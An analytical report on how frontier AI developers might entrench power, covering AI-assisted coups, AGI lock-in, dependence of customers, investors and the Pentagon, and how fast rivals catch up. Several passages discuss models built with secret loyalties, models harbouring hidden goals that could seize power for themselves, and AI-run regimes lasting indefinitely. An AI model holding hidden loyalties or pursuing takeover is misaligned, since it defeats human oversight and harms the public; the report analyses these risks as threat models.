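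States have used such powers against very rich companies. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, in October 2003, and a court declared his oil company, Yukos, bankrupt less than three years later. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. Democracies can act quickly too. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, although the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no power to do so. A government that already has the authority and the will to coerce a company can therefore act within days, while a new law can take years.

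Davidson accepts much of this. He says the government's "default monopoly on force" could give it a great deal of control over how companies use their AI. A president can also pursue power in public and claim to be acting lawfully, whereas an executive who relies on hidden loyalties has to worry that a better test will expose the plot years later. Davidson sees arguments on both sides about which is the greater danger.

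Coercion works only if officials know there is something to stop and can manage without the company. A hidden loyalty would give them no reason to act until it was too late. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, compares officials who depend on the company to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Once AI can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, defenders need AI to keep up. If one company's AI became far better than all the rest, the police and the army might have to depend on it, even for protection against that company. Using Anthropic as its example, the blog says we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Shutting down the company's data centers would then also shut down the country's defenses.

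This reply is strong for computer security, where attack and defense both run on software, but weaker for physical force, because soldiers don't need a company's AI to walk into a building and switch off the power. The state should therefore still be able to coerce the company as long as human soldiers make up most of the army and the country can survive an interruption in the company's services. Planned Obsolescence also limits its warning to the case of very rapid progress, and notes that the top three companies have stayed within a few months of one another.

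Relying on coercion is also risky. A government that can take over an AI company at short notice can also take over its models, which would give a president the exclusive access that executives have now. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make a company's power grab harder and an official's easier. Russia easily controlled Yukos, but it is a poor model for preventing the concentration of power.

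### Staff and second thoughts

A company's employees may be a better safeguard against a coup than the army, because they could find out about the plot earlier. Davidson agrees that a company could not tell its staff about a coup and expect them to keep quiet. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, adds that researchers often move between companies, which makes it harder for any company to keep a major secret. But this safeguard depends on the company needing a large staff. Automated research would extend the company's lead while reducing the number of employees who could expose a plot, so the safeguard would be weakest when the lead was most dangerous. In late 2026, humans still choose most research directions, and a plot would be hard to hide from them.

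Fear of their own AI might also deter executives from attempting a coup. Filan argues that anyone able to build a model with a secret loyalty should suspect that the model has secret goals of its own, and might use the coup to take power for itself. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that seems too risky for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replies that a company releasing a powerful model has already accepted some risk of this kind, and that training the model to serve an executive would not obviously increase it. He concedes that a plotter would probably have to get the model deployed in the military faster than rivals' models, which someone worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to do. This fear is likely to deter cautious executives, who were not the most likely to attempt a coup in the first place.

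### Why such control might last

Dictators eventually die, and many lose power earlier to their allies, their subjects or a foreign army. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could let a regime last far longer. They claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

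Human institutions drift because new members replace old ones and interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places, and compare them to find and repair errors. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then interrupt it. 80,000 Hours adds political reasons for the same conclusion. People whose labor has no value can't threaten to withhold it, an automated government can follow a leader's wishes after the leader's death, and a regime that rules the whole world has no foreign enemies.

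The argument is about what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. It also assumes that people can build AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it. If they can't, the ruler may lose power to the AI, which would end the dictatorship without returning control to the public.

A coup in one country would also leave other countries in place. Davidson imagines a Chinese dictatorship, made permanent by AI, competing or striking deals with a democratic United States. The United States could limit what the dictatorship did abroad, but might have little interest in freeing Chinese citizens. Forethought worries more about a coup in the country that leads in AI, because the new rulers might be able to dominate the rest of the world.

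The best chance of reversing a coup would probably come early, before AI had replaced most of the people whose cooperation the new rulers needed. Officials could still stop working and soldiers could still change sides, as after any other coup. If a group had taken power together, its members might also turn against each other. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a new regime in Washington would depend on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to sell, until its robots could build and operate chip factories at home.

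## How customers, investors and governments come to depend on developers

A developer could also entrench its power without any leap in capability, as customers, investors and governments come to depend on it. This would take longer than an intelligence explosion or a coup, but it has already begun, so we can check parts of it against contracts, company accounts and a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department.

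### The price of staying at the frontier

A developer pays for research and training before a model earns anything, and those costs are the same for a thousand customers as for a billion. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop. A company with 100 million paying customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The smaller company must charge more for a model of the same quality or lose money. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how this advantage grows. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power.

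Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in October 2026. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A Tom's Hardware tally of capital spending, which includes all of these companies except Oracle, rises from about $410 billion in 2025 to a planned $725 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is a little over 2 percent of US economic output, though some of the money goes abroad. By comparison, railroad spending peaked at nearly 5 percent in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026).

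These commitments show that hardly anyone could build a competitor from scratch, but not that frontier developers have leverage over their customers, and Alphabet is the only frontier developer among the five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, some of which sell competing AI. Kshirsagar therefore calls them subordinate partners of Microsoft and Amazon in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. That seems too strong today, since both developers now buy from several suppliers, but developers can be dependent too.

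Anthropic became less dependent on its backers in November 2026, when it raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press called the sale the biggest initial public offering ever. By the end of the first day, investors valued the whole company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so Anthropic had sold only about 5 percent of itself. It can now sign contracts for chips and electricity that a smaller rival could not afford. The valuation is a forecast of profits and has been unstable. The shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 percent above it on December 4.

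Revenue is evidence of what customers will pay, but it doesn't show whether they could leave. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. It may be keeping prices low to grow, but it relies on investors to cover its losses, while a company whose customers had nowhere else to go could charge them more.

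### Who reaches the customer

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the industry's largest companies already dominate AI. According to the institute, Google, Microsoft and Meta gathered so much data, computing power and money that they could edge out or buy any competitor. They also control products that people already use. Google, for example, added its AI to the office software it sells to businesses and raised the price. The institute also says these companies are rich enough to absorb short-term losses on AI products. It expects those that sell cloud services to gain most in the long run, because the AI market increases demand for those services.

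There is good evidence that the leading developers are dominant, but it doesn't show that their position is entrenched. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the challengers of 2023 and are now two of the three leaders, although they needed money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google to get there. The institute itself calls the industry's power "contingent, and poised for disruption". It also wrote that no profitable use of AI was on the horizon. Tens of billions of dollars in revenue have weakened that claim, though OpenAI is still losing money.

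The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is more worried about personal agents. These are AI assistants that shop, book travel and deal with public services on a person's behalf. Colville (2026) sets out the institute's case in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released such agents since the middle of 2026. If most people came to rely on agents from one or two of these companies, other businesses could reach customers only through those gatekeepers.

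A shop that dislikes Google's terms today can hope customers will type in its web address. It would lose that option if customers let an AI agent choose where to buy. The agent's owner could then charge high commissions, favor its partners, or use what it knows about each person to set the highest price they would accept. The owner would also influence which news people saw. Colville expects existing platforms to have a large head start because their agents can draw on products people already use. He counts 29 such products at Google and 18 at Microsoft.

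This is a forecast about a market that is only months old and in which six large companies compete. It also suggests that power would go to the companies that control phones, browsers and email accounts, which might not be the companies with the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to ask Google or Microsoft for access to many of the services their agents need. Gatekeeping could therefore help entrench Google but weaken the other two frontier developers.

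Having many chatbot users gives a company wide reach but little hold over people who use it to ask questions, because they can switch to another chatbot in a minute. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and a month later Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. Many people probably use both.

### When agents do a company's work

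A business that uses agents to handle its invoices or repair its software has more to lose by changing supplier, because it has connected the agents to its databases, decided what they may do without asking, and tested how they fail. Marciniak lists data, workflows, security processes and staff skills among the things a customer adapts to one supplier. Staff skills may be the hardest to replace. If the employees who used to process the invoices have left, the company can't do the work by hand while it changes supplier.

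The cost of switching roughly limits how much extra a supplier can charge. If switching would cost a customer S and the customer plans T years ahead, the supplier can charge up to S/T more per year than an equally good rival before the customer gains by leaving. If switching would cost $6 million and the company plans three years ahead, the limit is $2 million a year. A better rival model lowers the limit, and so does anything that makes switching cheaper. Coding agents could do the migration work that used to need programmers, rewriting the connections and testing them, so S might fall even as companies hand over more work.

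In 2025 most businesses had not committed themselves this far. US companies spent $37 billion on generative AI software that year, up from $11.5 billion in 2024, but according to Advisor Perspectives (2026) they spread much of it across many different tools. The article predicted that a few winners would emerge in 2026 as customers demanded results. Using fewer suppliers would make a company's software easier to manage, but it would also make switching suppliers harder.

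Companies that build products on a developer's model are in a weaker position, because their supplier may also be their competitor. The company running an AI model can see which applications attract heavy use, and often sells similar software itself. Kshirsagar points out that a railroad, by contrast, could not see which farms were most profitable and did not know how to run one. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that control of AI infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build future AI applications.

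### Too costly to let fail

Investors and lenders can come to depend on a developer without using its products. Suppose a developer agrees to rent a data center for ten years. The builder borrows against that contract, a pension fund buys the debt, and a chip maker includes the data center's chip order in its sales forecast. If the developer stops paying, all three lose money. A regulator considering a large fine or a ban therefore also has to worry about losses to the pension fund.

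AI financing is large enough to concern central banks. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Bank of England had warned it was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, warns that the chips bought with such borrowing could be obsolete within two or three years. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School was less worried in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025). He thought the big technology companies were well insulated, and that the danger to everyone else depended on how much risk investors and suppliers took on.

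A government might rescue a failing developer to protect its lenders. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, Scherer argues that a rescue would make the public pay for the industry's gambles and would be deeply unpopular. It probably would be unpopular, but governments rescued unpopular banks in 2008 because they feared that letting them fail would be worse.

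But a rescue doesn't always leave the same people in charge. The US government took a stake of almost 80 percent in the insurer AIG in 2008, and the next year it made the chief executive of General Motors resign as a condition of further help. A service can also keep running through bankruptcy while its owners lose everything. Customers of the telecommunications company WorldCom could still make calls after it went bankrupt in 2002. Financial exposure is therefore more likely to protect a developer's operations than its executives' power, unless fear of a crash stops regulators from acting.

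### What a crash would do to competition

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, published by the Brookings Institution, that an AI bust like the railroad busts could strengthen the dominant companies by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. After a crash, companies that depend on investors' money would struggle to pay for the next training run, while companies with profits from advertising or office software could cheaply acquire their models, staff and customers.

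Railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track, according to Kshirsagar. Telecommunications consolidated much faster. Several companies failed between 2000 and 2003, and by the middle of the decade a handful of carriers owned most of the broadband network.

Kshirsagar thinks an AI bust could be worse for competition than the railroad and fiber-optic busts were. Track and cable stayed useful for decades after their first owners went bankrupt, so other businesses benefited from the overbuilding. He gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, which would leave new entrants little worth buying. The big cloud companies assume five or six years in their accounts, and buildings and power connections last much longer. If the companies' estimate is closer to the truth, a crash could supply cheap computing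 power to new competitors. Kshirsagar himself suggests that open-weight models might remain useful after a crash.

Companies have found a way around merger review, which should be able to stop the worst takeovers. Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit*, describes deals in which a large company hires a startup's key people without buying the startup. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models. A crash would make many more startups willing to accept such an offer.

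Among frontier developers, Google would gain most from a crash because it has profits from other businesses to spend. OpenAI is losing money, so it is more likely to be acquired than to acquire others. Anthropic has the money from its share sale, but a crash would make it harder to raise more. Wheeler's argument therefore supports worrying about concentration in general more than about frontier developers as a group.

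### From market power to votes

In *Regulating AI* (2025), Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes a political version of Collingridge's dilemma. He assumes that policymakers learn what harm a technology does only by letting people use it, but use also makes the industry grow, and a larger industry has the political power to block rules. Early companies may also lobby for standards that suit their own technology.

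Political power doesn't rise in step with sales, however. Callander says it depends on how many votes an industry can deliver, which depends on how many voters work in the industry or its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry can spend, and whether its voters live where they can affect an election. Frontier developers have plenty of money to spend but are fairly weak on the other three factors. They employ few people for their size. Data centers spread the industry across more districts, but most of the work ends with construction. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running.

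The developers still spend modestly on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal lobbying for 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta. Election money has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation.

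The cryptocurrency industry has shown how quickly political spending can start. Callander notes that it was the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. The president also supported the law, so we can't credit the money alone. The AI industry has had less success. Many technology companies supported a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that same month to drop it.

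The November 2026 midterm elections don't suggest that the AI industry controls election results. The Democrats won, and Reuters reported that investors worried the victory would slow data center construction. This is weak evidence about the power of campaign money, because Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties and may have won individual races that mattered to it. The division between the two AI groups may matter more. Callander argues that a politically divided industry is less able to overwhelm lawmakers, and that the rival sides may reveal useful information about the technology. The two sides would probably still unite against a measure that threatened both, such as a forced breakup.

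Politicians may also protect AI companies without any lobbying. Axios reported that business investment driven by the AI build-out had helped raise US growth to an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Slowing the build-out would risk slowing the economy, and voters tend to blame whoever is in office for a weak economy. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman fears a return to the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age, when railroad companies dominated American politics. The railroads had both money and a hold over local economies, but data centers give the AI industry much less of a hold over them.

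### The Pentagon without Claude

Governments are customers too, and can adopt AI quickly when it costs them almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that the company had already been supporting the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks.

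The dispute that followed is the best test so far of who depends on whom. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

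On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These positions don't fit together well, because a government has no need to compel a supplier it can easily replace and shouldn't want a product from one it considers dangerous.

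Anthropic still refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The department confirmed the supply-chain label in a letter on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

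The transition took a little over seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, who is in charge of the department's technology, as saying in September that about 90 percent of the work had moved. He admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC report, confirmed that the department had stopped using Claude, which had helped it analyze intelligence through a system called Maven. That was more than a month after the deadline, and nobody explained the delay, according to *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026).

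Michael said soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own side's decision, but the department did find substitutes. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed missing features, such as access to email, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

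The department hurt Anthropic too. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the supply-chain label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which would be many times the value of its contract. The courts gave it only partial protection. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second label, imposed under a different law. When it weighed the harm to each side earlier in the case, the same court had described Anthropic's as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic's record share sale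 two months after the September ruling suggests that investors also saw the risk as contained.

Neither side was indispensable. Anthropic's leverage lasted only as long as it took to install a replacement, and it was weaker than people arguing about a corporate veto implied. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the department was using Claude. The government could order Anthropic's removal in three days but needed most of a year to carry it out.

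The result might have been different if Anthropic had cut off service in February, in the middle of a war, instead of helping the department switch to other developers. It would certainly have been different if OpenAI, Google and xAI had not offered good enough models on terms the department could accept. The department now plans to use several models at once, which is the easiest way to protect against this kind of dependence.

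### Years to build, years to undo

The cases above give rough times for each form of dependence. Each time comes from a single example, sometimes from another industry, so only large differences between the times are meaningful.

| Form of dependence | Years to build | Years to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers for frontier models | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3, for a rival that can pay |
| Cloud services and distribution | 10 to 20 | 5 or more |
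| Agents doing a company's work | 1 to 3 | ½ to 2 |
| A government's reliance on one supplier | About 2 | Under 1, with substitutes ready |
| Financial exposure | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5, after a rescue |
| Political influence | About 2 | 2 to 30 |

The figure for distribution reflects how slowly competition cases move. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020, won in 2024, and obtained a court order on remedies only in 2025. The figure for financial exposure is based on AIG, because the Treasury sold its last shares in the company four years after the rescue. The figure for agents is a guess based on the Pentagon's seven months, since few businesses have yet had to replace a supplier that does much of their work.

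Political influence varies the most in how long it lasts, because an election can end it in two years or leave it in place for decades. Congress first regulated the railroads in 1887, 14 years after the Panic of 1873, and Kshirsagar writes that the limits took almost two more decades to become effective. If AI companies gained that kind of influence, they could also delay the measures meant to undo the other forms of dependence.

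The shorter switching times all depend on a comparable model being available from another supplier. Changing supplier took the Pentagon seven months when the alternatives were about as good as Claude. If automated research had given Anthropic a lead of a year or more, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and having noticeably worse intelligence analysis during a war.

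## What lets rivals catch up

The Pentagon could replace Claude because rivals had already caught up. If rivals usually catch up within a few months, a frontier developer has only that long to raise prices or make demands before its customers can switch, and governments would have more time to act than the fastest forecasts suggest. The record since 2023 supports much of this argument, but it covers only released models.

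### How a lead erodes

Ideas spread even when companies try to keep them secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Developers now publish less, but a new product still shows rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models without explaining how it had trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched them 130 days later with its R1 model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). DeepSeek also published its method, so other companies could copy it.

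Employees who move to a rival can't legally take documents, but they remember which experiments worked and which wasted months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with researchers from several leading companies. By March 2026 it ranked second on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Only 22 points separated Anthropic in first place from OpenAI in fourth, which means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. Besides hiring researchers, xAI had to spend billions of dollars on chips.

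A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and the part about Claude Opus 4.8 is doubtful because GLM-5.2 came out only 19 days after it, according to release dates listed by Epoch AI. A rival also can't begin distillation until it has access to the leader's model, so the technique doesn't help it match a model that the leader uses only internally.

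Better algorithms and chips make it cheaper to match last year's best models. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V4-Pro almost equaled the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the training computation, although the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Running a model also gets cheaper. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a home computer match frontier performance within a year. However, leaders benefit from the same savings and can spend them on a better model, so rivals that reach a leader's earlier level may still be behind.

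Open-weight models let a company start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. They also limit what a developer can charge for abilities that are no longer new. But the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A developer could therefore always have something new to sell, even if rivals matched each advantage within months.

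### Three months behind, or seven

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

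Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in October, but only for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Timing explains part of the difference. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so Epoch AI was measuring an older open-weight model. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

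Closed models also improved at hacking in a sudden jump. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gains made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest the institute has seen. An open-weight model that has almost matched such a jump still counts as equal to the closed models from before it. The period six to seven months before Epoch AI's analysis was mid-March to mid-April, which fits this explanation.

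Other organizations have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index and averaged the lag over the first months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measure of task length. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, compared GLM-5.2 with older American models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over.

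| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, so the numbers from Raschka and Barry don't show that hacking skills are harder to copy.

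Whether the test questions are public probably matters more. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October so that 60 percent relied on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. The new version also tests different subjects, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the move away from public questions. Still, three months is probably too short an estimate for work that doesn't resemble a public test.

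A consistent trend is hard to see. AISI's figure fell from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend line and jokingly forecast that open models would catch up on December 3, but on that day Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. Dborin's average over 18 tests was flat, at just under five months. The most recent cybersecurity result is similar. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open-weight model matched a closed model that Anthropic had released about five months before Moonshot published the weights.

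### First place changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score of any released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, 17 more models had taken the lead. They typically kept it for about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

Companies have kept the lead for longer than their individual models have, because a developer's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI made five of the six models that led longest. Its o1-mini and then its o1 led for a combined 194 days, until March 2025. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, then four OpenAI models in a row held it from December until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took over in June 2026. Some of the score differences are too small to mean much. Claude Fable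 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored within a point of each other, so Epoch AI's two analyses differ on whether Claude Fable 5 overtook it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google was closer to the top than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leader also depends on the field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 was better than Astra at software engineering. Five companies, including Meta and Moonshot, each had the best model on at least one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests.

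No AI developer has stayed in first place, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all remained near the top. Their rivalry protects customers, who can bargain or leave, but it protects a legislature less if all three oppose the same law.

### AI as a normal technology

A capability lead gives a developer less leverage if society takes a long time to put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slow. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects, rather than a separate species with a will of its own. They distinguish between improving a technology, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because workers have to learn new skills and organizations have to change how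 they operate. Factories that installed electric motors gained little for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. AI may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but the drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and they ask whether drug testing could be faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for one developer to become the only supplier.

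If they are right, governments have years to respond to any route to entrenched power that requires other people to adopt AI. Those routes include a coup with AI weapons and most businesses coming to depend on AI agents, and officials could see either one developing.

This argument is weaker for automated AI research, because a developer doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its models. Its lead could grow while its customers were still reorganizing. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this possibility. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had produced on open-ended research. This is good evidence that AI can't yet do all the work of a researcher, but it gives little indication of how long that will remain true.

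Customers can also become dependent before AI has transformed their work, as the Pentagon did. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled. An organization that is slow to adopt AI may be equally slow to change suppliers, so slow change can delay a developer's leverage but also preserve it.

### What public comparisons leave out

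Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If h is the time a company uses a model internally before releasing it, then

true lead = public lag + h(leader) − h(rival)

Suppose a rival releases an equally good model three months after the leader does. If the leader had used its model for five months before release and the rival for only one, the true lead is seven months. The gap between releases equals the true lead only if both companies wait equally long before releasing.

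Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the lead was probably longer than five months, unless Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself for as long before releasing it. Comparisons can also overstate a lead. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service in October, before publishing its weights, so Moonshot took less than Raschka's 64 days to match Claude Fable 5.1.

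A company whose model matches the leader's test scores may still be unable to serve the leader's customers. Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo, but its 1.1 trillion parameters take up more than a terabyte of memory even at one byte each, so running it requires a server full of expensive chips. Cloud companies can host open-weight models for smaller customers, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes data centers that few rivals have. Chips are especially scarce in China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into the country through Malaysia.

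Good test results in one area may not carry over to another. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of Artificial Analysis's coding tests, but completed only 34 percent of a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers could pull further ahead by training continuously on user feedback. A rival with few users could not easily do the same.

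Only a few companies pay for open-weight models near the frontier, and they can stop. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark private a year later. Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private. According to Interconnects, the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model. Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, but those models soon fall behind. If every company stopped publishing weights today, the lag by Raschka's method would grow from three months to fifteen within a year.

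A constant lag would also matter more if progress accelerated. Rivals could speed up distillation somewhat, but they would still need months to hire researchers and years to build data centers. A leader that expected an intelligence explosion might stop selling its best models. Rivals could then no longer distill them, and outsiders would have no way to measure the lead.

### Signs to watch in 2027

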